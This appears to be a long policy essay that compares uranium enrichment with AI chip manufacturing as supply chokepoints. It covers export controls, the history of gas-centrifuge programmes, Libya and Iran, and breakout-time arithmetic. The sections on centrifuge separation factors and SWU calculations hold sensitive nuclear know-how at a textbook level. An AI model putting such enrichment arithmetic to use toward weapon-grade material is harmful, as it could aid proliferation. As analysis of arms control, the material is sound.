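# Uranium enrichment and AI chipmaking compared as supply chokepoints

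## How bomb fuel and AI chips are made, and what makes a step a chokepoint

A supply chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace or bypass. Those suppliers can decide, at least for a time, who else gets the product. Nuclear weapons have depended on such steps since the 1940s. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants that most countries lack. Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, depends on different chokepoints. Companies train and run it on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply most of what the best ones require. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration of supply to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from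 China.

Nuclear controls are decades older than controls on AI chips, and people who write about AI policy have borrowed from them freely. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on how bomb fuel and AI chips are made.

### From ore to fissile material

Uranium ore is fairly common, and companies mine it on several continents. The hard part of making bomb fuel is separating the isotopes. About 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them.

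A mill extracts uranium from the ore as a concentrated powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then raises the gas's share of uranium-235 in many small steps. Nearly all enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that exploit the slight difference in weight between uranium isotopes. Each centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators run thousands of them. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these, so civilian enrichment plants worry neighbouring countries. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU).

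Plutonium barely exists in nature, but every uranium reactor makes some, because part of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. A country whose reactor runs on natural uranium can produce plutonium this way without enriching any uranium.

Governments control nearly every step of the nuclear supply chain, but some steps much more strictly than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) likens many of the measures to bookkeeping, in which authorities record who produces the material, where it goes and how its owners use it, from the mine onward, and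 support the records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. Exporting states also coordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose lists cover nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Enrichment and reprocessing face the strictest controls because nobody can make a bomb from the material at earlier stages.

Enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium both have peaceful uses. France has reprocessed fuel from its power stations for decades, and some research reactors still use highly enriched uranium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) therefore overstates the case when it says that neither process has a peaceful purpose. Both can still be distinguished from civilian nuclear power, because a country can generate nuclear electricity from imported low-enriched fuel without ever owning an enrichment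 or reprocessing plant.

### From design to accelerator

The processor that does the heavy arithmetic of AI, usually called an accelerator, starts as a design. Nvidia dominates this step. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. Google, AMD and Amazon also design accelerators. All four companies send their designs to outside factories, called fabs, which build the chips on discs of silicon called wafers.

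Inside the fab, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Other tools then etch the pattern, add material and measure the result, layer after layer, until the wafer holds many copies of the chip. The share of copies that work, called the yield, determines much of the cost. The industry labels its generations, or nodes, in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, though it stopped matching any actual dimension on the chip long ago. The research group Epoch AI counts wafers made at the 3 to 5 nm nodes of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, as the ones that matter for AI accelerators. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the machines for it.

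The fab produces a logic die, the part that computes. The die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the die and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin silicon base with very dense wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. The packaged chip is then tested, assembled into a server and installed in a data centre.

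These steps differ in how much of their output goes to AI. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, by value, in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. An official who wanted to count AI chips would therefore learn more at a packaging line than from a fab's total wafer output. Epoch AI also found that packaging limited supply in late 2024 and early 2025. Such a shortage is a bottleneck, which customers can get past by waiting or paying more, whereas a step is a chokepoint if the supplier can refuse a customer at any price.

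The United States controls exports of both finished products and chipmaking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the relevant export categories for finished products, 3A090 and 4A090, and rates these controls as the most fully operational hardware-level enforcement measure. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Sebastian Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that equipment is the foundation of the controls. Five companies (ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking tools. Three of them are American, and every advanced fab needs American technology. Washington therefore claims authority over any chip made with that technology, even if a foreign firm designed it and a Taiwanese fab produced it. The first Trump administration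 applied this approach to a single company, Huawei, in 2020, and the Biden administration extended it to certain classes of chip for all of China. According to American Action Forum, the Netherlands and Japan have worked with Washington since 2022 to restrict equipment sales.

The chip rules have been far less stable than the nuclear ones. In April 2025, the US government blocked exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China.

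### Narrowness, durability and monitorability

Chokepoints can fail in several ways, and it helps to measure them separately.

A step's narrowness depends on how many suppliers it has and how many ways there are around them. Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, but a single company for some steps in chipmaking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) repeats the range, compares it with one to three firms at many steps of the AI chain, and concludes that the AI chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Belfield also co-wrote the earlier paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets general industrial goods that a nuclear plant needs against complete lithography machines. Complete centrifuges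 would be a closer match, and hardly anyone offers those to a newcomer either.

Counting suppliers also leaves out the ways around a chokepoint. A state that cannot buy centrifuges may build its own or pursue plutonium instead, and one that cannot buy EUV machines may get more out of older machines. A company that cannot buy chips may rent time on them in someone else's data centre, an option with no equivalent in the nuclear chain. It is unclear how far US law prevents this. McGuire said in 2026 that nothing stopped Chinese firms from training models on American cloud services, while American Action Forum describes export controls as having expanded to cover remote computing.

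A chokepoint's durability is how long it can deny a state what it needs. For fissile material, denial fails once a state has enough for a weapon. Waiting does not reverse this, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 a far longer one. Chips wear out or become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts their working life at only a few years, and so treats exports of chipmaking capacity as a greater concern than exports of chips.

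A bomb built to a 1945 design is still a bomb, but a chip industry under export controls has to chase a frontier that keeps moving. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) places the best Chinese accelerators, on paper, closer to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to what it sells now. Camba's *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) argues that chip controls will last because each new generation of American chips restores the gap, and sales of weaker, permitted chips to China help pay for the next generation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disagrees, arguing that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. The two papers are partly addressing different questions, since Camba is mostly concerned with access to the best hardware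 and Chatham House with access to capable AI. A country can lack the best hardware for years and still get quite a lot of access to capable AI.

Monitorability is how reliably outsiders would notice a hidden plant or a diverted product. Camba's five dimensions for scoring chokepoints do not include it, but arms control depends on it. Monitorability may differ greatly between a plant and its product. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because the size and complexity required are too great. But they also report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise finds that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, though this advantage would shrink if production spread to more sites. The draft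 treaty would therefore put monitors on HBM production, logic fabrication and every later step, and on key inputs such as EUV machines.

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that inspectors' instruments can identify, which chips do not. Sastry and colleagues concede that a crate of AI accelerators is harder to pick out at a port than a shipment of nuclear material.

### Which part of the chip chain resembles uranium?

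Writers who compare chips with bomb fuel disagree about which parts of the two supply chains correspond. Sastry and colleagues liken training an AI model to enriching uranium. Miners and millers turn ore into yellowcake, which an enrichment plant makes into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, a fab turns raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, can be measured along the way, and end in something that people can use well or badly. Sastry and colleagues also note that the analogy is imperfect, because a centrifuge changes the uranium that passes through it, while a chip stays in place and processes data. Strictly speaking, a chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

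*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares limits on advanced lithography, which is upstream of finished chips, with limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology, but warns that the parallel is imperfect. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, groups their strategy with others that adapt non-proliferation to the control of physical inputs. Their strategy includes securing computing hardware and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

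The choice of analogy affects what a regime should monitor. If chips are like enriched uranium, the regime has to account for each one until the end of its life. If they are like centrifuges, it matters more who runs them and for what purpose. If the lithography machine is the counterpart of enrichment technology, the regime should focus its controls on the factory.

None of these versions accounts well for model weights. Published information about bomb design has seldom been enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the fissile material. But someone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it, and without most of the chips that training required. A chokepoint in chips therefore restricts who can make a model but does little to restrict who can copy one. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a serious limit to their own analogy.

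*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an opinion article by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison most flatly. It argues that AI has "no equivalent excludable input" to plutonium or enriched uranium, meaning an input that its holders can keep others from getting. Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can obtain without them. Chips come closest to such an input, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia processors into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a good model needs. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot stop it. Kahn and Horowitz also think that the two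 technologies offer different kinds of advantage, because even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees.

Uranium ore is widespread and plutonium is manufactured, so bomb fuel is not a rare mineral from a few places, as part of their case assumes. The difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing, along with the rules around them, keeps most states from making it. That barrier of machinery and skill is much like the one around advanced chips. The disagreement is then about how high each barrier is and how long it will last, which is an empirical question.

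Klyman and Piliero share much of this scepticism but concede more about hardware, accepting that bombs and large AI models both require finite physical inputs and that governments can limit who gets the chips. They doubt the comparison because finished models are easy to copy and because companies build far more notable models than governments do (51 compared with two in 2023). Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that it can be useful even where it fails, because people can learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

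Outside the research literature, the argument is now about chip sales to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likening H200 exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A few months later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the enriched-uranium comparison to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called it "a lousy analogy" and said that the Chinese can make such chips themselves. Patel replied that founders of Chinese AI companies still say they are short of computing power. Patel thinks chips have no danger threshold comparable to a bomb's worth of uranium, because every additional chip helps to train a better model.

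## How many states built the gas centrifuge, and what controls cost them

Kahn and Horowitz treat enriched uranium as something exporters can withhold. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that this stopped being true decades ago. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks nearly every state could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. If so, something other than scarce technology has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

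### Why the centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion

The big American enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Engineers express the tiny gain from each pass as a separation factor, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp put this factor at no more than 1.004 for diffusion, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for a typical centrifuge.

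These factors multiply from stage to stage, so a small difference in the factor makes a large difference in the number of stages needed. To turn natural uranium into weapon-grade material, a plant has to raise the ratio about 1,250-fold. The smallest possible number of stages is the logarithm of 1,250 divided by the logarithm of the separation factor, which is about 1,800 for diffusion and 39 for a centrifuge with a factor of 1.2. The Physics Today article gives 30 to 40 for first-generation machines.

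A diffusion plant therefore has to be enormous, while a centrifuge plant can start small and grow by adding cheap, identical units. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the two. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought in 2014 that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

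The United States had an early lead in centrifuges but gave it up. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) recounts that the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge while it was still immature, and that American officials afterwards saw it as no rival to their existing diffusion plants. Five years later, US spies learned that Soviet designers had made important progress. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) dates the successful Soviet machine to 1953 and the first Soviet centrifuge plant to 1957. By 1970 the centrifuge was the most economical way to enrich uranium. It appealed to countries that wanted reactor fuel without depending on the United States or the Soviet Union, even more so after the United States briefly stopped taking enrichment orders in 1973.

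### What export controls cover

An early study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a small number of weapons, although it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. The study is among the documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Other documents from the Archive show that the Eisenhower administration decided on secrecy and export controls and sought a secrecy agreement with the British, Germans and Dutch. That understanding has been in effect since 1960.

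By the time controls were introduced, the US government had already published much of the basic research. Kemp counts nine countries that had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade.

Modern control lists restrict centrifuge rotors (the spinning tubes), the strong, light materials used to make them, and the electrical drives that set their speed most tightly. Kemp objects that these lists mainly constrain high-performance machines. A simple centrifuge of the early Soviet type needs few or none of the listed items.

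Governments can also apply "catch-all" controls, which forbid the sale of any ordinary product if the exporter has reason to think it will go to a weapons programme. They could in principle stop even a simple centrifuge effort, but only if somebody discovers the programme and most exporting countries agree that its purpose is military. Buyers can hide behind front companies, and the maker of an ordinary industrial part may not know that a particular sale needs a licence.

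### Kemp's count of centrifuge programmes

Kemp examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the technical requirements of the machine. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that the research included interviews with programme technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp also drew on formerly secret US and British government studies. The abstract of Kemp's article refers to twenty countries, which is consistent with 21 programmes if one country ran two.

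Accounts differ on how many of the twenty countries succeeded alone. Jenkins gives thirteen in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp gives fourteen in his chapter in Sokolski's volume, as does Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article. Kemp's own figure is the better one to use. The difference could come from a borderline case such as Brazil, which German engineers appear to have helped, though it already had a programme when they did.

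The argument depends more on how success and help are defined than on whether one country is added or removed. Kemp's twenty countries include Libya, whose centrifuge programme never worked, so the count covers countries that "built or acquired" the technology, a phrase from an earlier Kemp article quoted in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). The phrase "without foreign assistance" is also loose. Almost all the programmes that began in the 1960s and 1970s started from research that the US government had released, and Britain, which Kemp treats as an independent case, received American technology in 1960.

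Seventeen of the twenty countries began with simple machines. The teams were small. The American and British programmes of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's was the slowest independent programme on record. It took almost six years to get a small group of centrifuges working together, but it started with three people and never had more than six. Across the unaided programmes with known dates, the average time to develop a basic machine that a factory could mass-produce was 25 months, plus or minus 11 months. This excludes the time to build a plant, enrich the uranium and design a weapon.

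Kemp concludes that technology was once a barrier to enrichment but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The chapter gives a later date for poorer countries, nearly all of which could get the necessary technology and information by the end of the 1990s. Kemp writes that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while the skills of states have grown, so a country that wants a basic centrifuge is still trying to match a machine from the 1950s.

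The argument is weakest where it generalises from these cases to "nearly any country". Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and South Africa all obtained foreign help at some stage. Without them, Kemp's list consists mostly of rich industrial countries, along with the Soviet Union, China, India, Israel and Brazil, which all had substantial scientific establishments. No small, poor country on the list succeeded without help. The list also leaves out countries that tried to develop a centrifuge and gave up before getting one, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The case for poorer countries rests on how little the machine requires, which is decent evidence about the engineering but weaker evidence about whether a government could organise the work.

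### Libya, and the price of buying abroad

Libya is the clearest case of a government that could not build the gas centrifuge. Its nuclear programme failed repeatedly over three decades, according to Braut-Hegghammer (2016), until Muammar Gaddafi's government abandoned it in late 2003. Libya first tried to develop centrifuges itself, then became a customer of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold stolen centrifuge designs, but neither attempt succeeded. Kemp attributes this largely to the state's inability to organise a stable development programme.

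Montgomery explains Libya's results more fully in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Khan's drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without the practical knowledge of why the designers had made their choices. Some of the parts were used or broken. The centrifuge was a demanding design that its European developers had already abandoned. Libya may also have wanted the programme as a bargaining chip at least as much as a route to a weapon. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious interest in making these sales look harmless, but Libya's results support his claim.

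Libya managed to buy centrifuge parts despite export controls, but the controls left it dependent on an illegal supply network that foreign intelligence services infiltrated. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to the ship on which it was intercepted. Libya then gave up the programme in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West. A country with a working industry of its own would have been better able to continue without the network.

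Iraq fits the pattern less well because the Gulf War stopped its centrifuge programme, although Kemp told MIT News that Iraq's institutions were "possibly" a limit too. The programme began in 1987 and floundered until German engineers helped Iraq build and test a machine, shortly before the war began in January 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait.

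It is hard to say how much controls delayed Pakistan's centrifuge program. Kemp estimates that the country needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, against an average of about two for countries that developed simple machines on their own. But most of the extra four years seem to have come from Khan's stolen drawings, because Pakistan dropped a simpler planned centrifuge for a more advanced one that its engineers struggled to make. Jenkins reports that Kemp does think controls can make a state develop the technology itself and spend time fixing problems, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. Nextgov adds that, in Kemp's view, controls still restrain routes to fissile material that do not use centrifuges.

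Other specialists see foreign buying as a sign that the buyers needed help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea looked for centrifuges abroad because they lacked the ability to make them. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, considers access to certain industrial goods as important as expertise, according to the Wilson Center. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had programmes before any help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Nobody can check that, because both countries received help. Montgomery, whose view falls in between, argues that the buyers doubted their own factories and hoped to get a bomb quickly, and that the purchases then tied them to a design that suited neither their industry nor their engineers.

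Purchases leave traces that investigators can follow. The dimensions of aluminium tubes ordered by North Korea revealed its interest in centrifuges, although a similar-looking Iraqi order turned out to be for rocket motors. Montgomery counts the spread of Khan's technology as a net success for non-proliferation, because it slowed the buyers down and exposed them. Kemp, however, argues that as governments shut down the black market, the next state that wants a bomb has more reason to develop a simple centrifuge at home, where export controls do little and discovery is less likely.

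### Why so few states have the bomb

Bomb projects have become slower, although they should have become faster if centrifuges are this easy to build. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discusses figures from the political scientist Jacques Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. Seven states began bomb projects between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that tried from 1970 on, only three had succeeded when the book appeared, and the average time had risen to seventeen years.

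Hymans blames management, arguing that scientists and engineers work well when the state respects their professional judgement and badly when a ruler can interfere at will. Later projects were more often run under such rulers, and neither money nor attention from the top could make up for the interference. This agrees with what Kemp says about Libya, but Hymans thinks management explains much more.

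Of the ten later cases, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa got the bomb, Iran's outcome was still open, and Libya, Iraq, Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Korea and Syria failed. Not all of the failures were due to bad management. South Korea gave up under pressure from allies it depended on for security, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Brazil failed to get a bomb, yet Kemp credits it with centrifuges. Among the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani is not convinced that meddling leaders account for the failures. Hymans's dividing line at 1970 is also a problem for his argument, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year and exporters began to coordinate their controls soon afterwards. With ten cases, it is very hard to separate the effect of bad management from that of outside pressure.

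Lack of desire explains why some countries never got as far as Hymans's list. Kemp's twenty include all nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which built bombs and later dismantled them. Of these ten, only Pakistan made its first bomb with centrifuges. Seven of the other ten countries (Australia, Brazil, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden) developed centrifuges and have no nuclear weapons. Denial of the technology cannot explain this, since they had the machines, and incompetence is an implausible explanation for most of them. Kemp thinks such states are content to have the option of building a weapon and unwilling to damage their economic and security ties by building one. Montgomery likewise attributes the limited nuclear weapons efforts of Sweden, Australia, West Germany, Japan and Brazil to the lack of a clear motive.

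This reasoning risks being circular, because it is easy to infer from a country's restraint that it never much wanted the bomb. Montgomery concedes that motivation is hard to study. Policy also affects how much countries want the bomb. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jenkins suggests that its members value the mutual security it gives them and do not want an arms race with their neighbours. Kemp would put more effort into reducing both the prestige of nuclear weapons and the threats that make governments want them.

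Denying technology seems to matter most for the states in between, which want a weapon but are not organised well enough to build everything themselves. Montgomery counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, most of which helped the recipients only to a limited extent. In these cases, controls and poor management reinforced each other, because a badly run programme depends more on imports, and controls make imports slower, less reliable and easier to trace. Kemp accepts this for Libya but expects it to apply to only a few future cases.

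Michael Chase, another of Hymans's reviewers, argues that if good management makes a bomb project succeed, the countries most likely to succeed quickly are well-run American allies in dangerous regions, such as South Korea and Japan. Export controls would do little to slow either of them for long. They hold back mainly because they trust the United States to defend them, and they could lose that trust much faster than Libya could have built a competent engineering programme.

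## Iran's breakout time and the loss of inspections

Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network, learned to make the machines itself, and by June 2025 had more than 20,000 of them. Export controls cannot take centrifuges away from a country that builds its own, so other governments concentrated on how much warning they would get if Iran decided to make a bomb. They usually express this as breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb using its known plants and stocks.

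IAEA inspections are supposed to reveal a state's attempt to enrich its uranium further early enough for other governments to respond, although safeguards do not physically stop the enrichment. A breakout time of a year leaves time for negotiation, sanctions or an attack, but a state that needs only a few days might finish between two inspections.

### The arithmetic of separative work

Breakout estimates start from the separative work unit (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of waste. Let f, p and w stand for the share of uranium-235 in each, written as a fraction. The separative work is then

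P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here x/(1 − x) is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other. The formula adds the values of the two streams that leave the plant and subtracts the value of the feed, to give the amount of sorting the plant has done. The waste is included because stripping more uranium-235 out of it takes effort. With masses in kilograms, the result is in SWU. SWU do not measure energy, and two centrifuge designs can use very different amounts of electricity for the same separative work.

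Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium at 90% from natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves 0.3% in the waste. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in either the product or the waste. The feed must therefore weigh (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, and all but one kilogram of it becomes waste. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

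1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

If the plant starts with uranium that somebody has already enriched, much less work remains. The table keeps the waste at 0.3% throughout.

| Uranium-235 in the feed | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work remaining | Share of the full 193 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |
| 3.5% (reactor fuel) | 28 kg | 71 SWU | 37% |
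| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 2% |

A plant that enriches uranium to 3.5% for ordinary reactor fuel has done 63% of the work towards weapon-grade uranium. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.5% there are about 28, so four-fifths of the unwanted atoms are gone and the plant has 28 kg left to process instead of 218 kg. At 60% there are only two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235. Reaching 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90.

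Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is therefore also needed to make fuel for a power station. Inspectors can confirm that a plant is making reactor fuel, but they cannot tell from this whether its owner will enrich the uranium further.

Breakout time is the separative work needed to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, divided by the capacity of the state's plants in SWU per year. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. That is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, which takes some 5,400 SWU to produce from natural uranium. A similar calculation is possible for AI chips, using stocks of parts and factory capacity.

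### Iran's breakout time up to June 2025

An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment programme in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in early 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants. It had been working on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years. Inspectors then found undeclared enrichment experiments and a document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a weapon. Iran said the document had arrived unrequested with Khan's centrifuge drawings. US intelligence later judged that Iran had halted a weapons programme in autumn 2003.

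Iran suspended enrichment that November and resumed it in January 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA's board then reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. Iran, which claims a right to enrich, kept adding centrifuges. In 2009 it admitted to a second enrichment site, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Fordow began as part of the earlier weapons programme and was designed to make weapon-grade uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

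By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the Obama administration put its breakout time at two to three months. The nuclear deal of July 2015 cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, all IR-1s, the oldest model. It limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. The administration estimated that these limits lengthened breakout time to at least a year.

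The formula gives a similar result. Independent estimates put the IR-1's output at a little under one SWU a year. At 0.9 SWU each, the permitted machines could do about 4,600 SWU a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb, using the permitted stock first and then natural uranium, would take about 4,400 SWU, or slightly less than a year of uninterrupted work, plus time to rearrange the plant.

The deal also let inspectors monitor the supply chain inside Iran, from the equipment that made centrifuge rotors to uranium from the ore-concentrate stage onward. This made a secret enrichment plant harder to set up, because it would have needed both centrifuges and uranium. Critics objected that the deal's main limits would expire, after ten years for centrifuge numbers and fifteen for the uranium stockpile.

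The limits did not last that long. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one at a time. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran honored none of them from 23 February 2021, when it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Two months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

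By September 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in 12 days and for six within a month, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). Iran had better centrifuges by then, but the change in its uranium stock alone could account for the drop in breakout time. If the 5,060 old centrifuges had started with uranium enriched to 60%, one bomb's worth would have required only about 126 SWU, which would in theory take them roughly ten days.

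Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% had reached 408.6 kg by 17 May 2025, almost 50% more than in February, according to IAEA figures reported by Fortune (2025). About 42 kg of this is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further. Forty-two kilograms at 60% contain 25 kg of uranium-235, so the figure allows for almost no loss to the waste. The institute now estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three days, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at probably less than a week.

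Differences of a few days hardly mattered by this point. Before the war, inspectors last visited Natanz's main plant on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. They might have caught a breakout in progress, but other governments would have had very little time to respond except by bombing.

### What breakout estimates leave out

A state that has weapon-grade uranium still has to turn the gas into metal, shape it, surround it with a working explosive system and find a way to deliver the bomb. According to Middle East Eye (2026), US intelligence thought before the June 2025 strikes that Iran would need about three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb. Producing the uranium accounted for only days of that time.

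Outsiders know much less about the weapon-building part. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), of the Institute for Science and International Security, complained in March that the IAEA's quarterly reports obscured perhaps the most critical concern, that Iran's weapon work was progressing steadily out of inspectors' sight. US intelligence agencies said publicly the same month that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. It is hard to check which view is right, because weapon design can go on in ordinary laboratories and offices, where inspectors have no equivalent of centrifuges to count.

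The estimates also assume that the centrifuges work properly. Centrifuges are delicate and tend to fail when operators change their speed, and the IR-1 has a poor reliability record. A plant laid out for reactor fuel is inefficient at making bomb material, and changing its pipework can take weeks or months. These problems would make a real breakout slower than estimated, although they matter less when the starting material is at 60% because little enrichment work remains.

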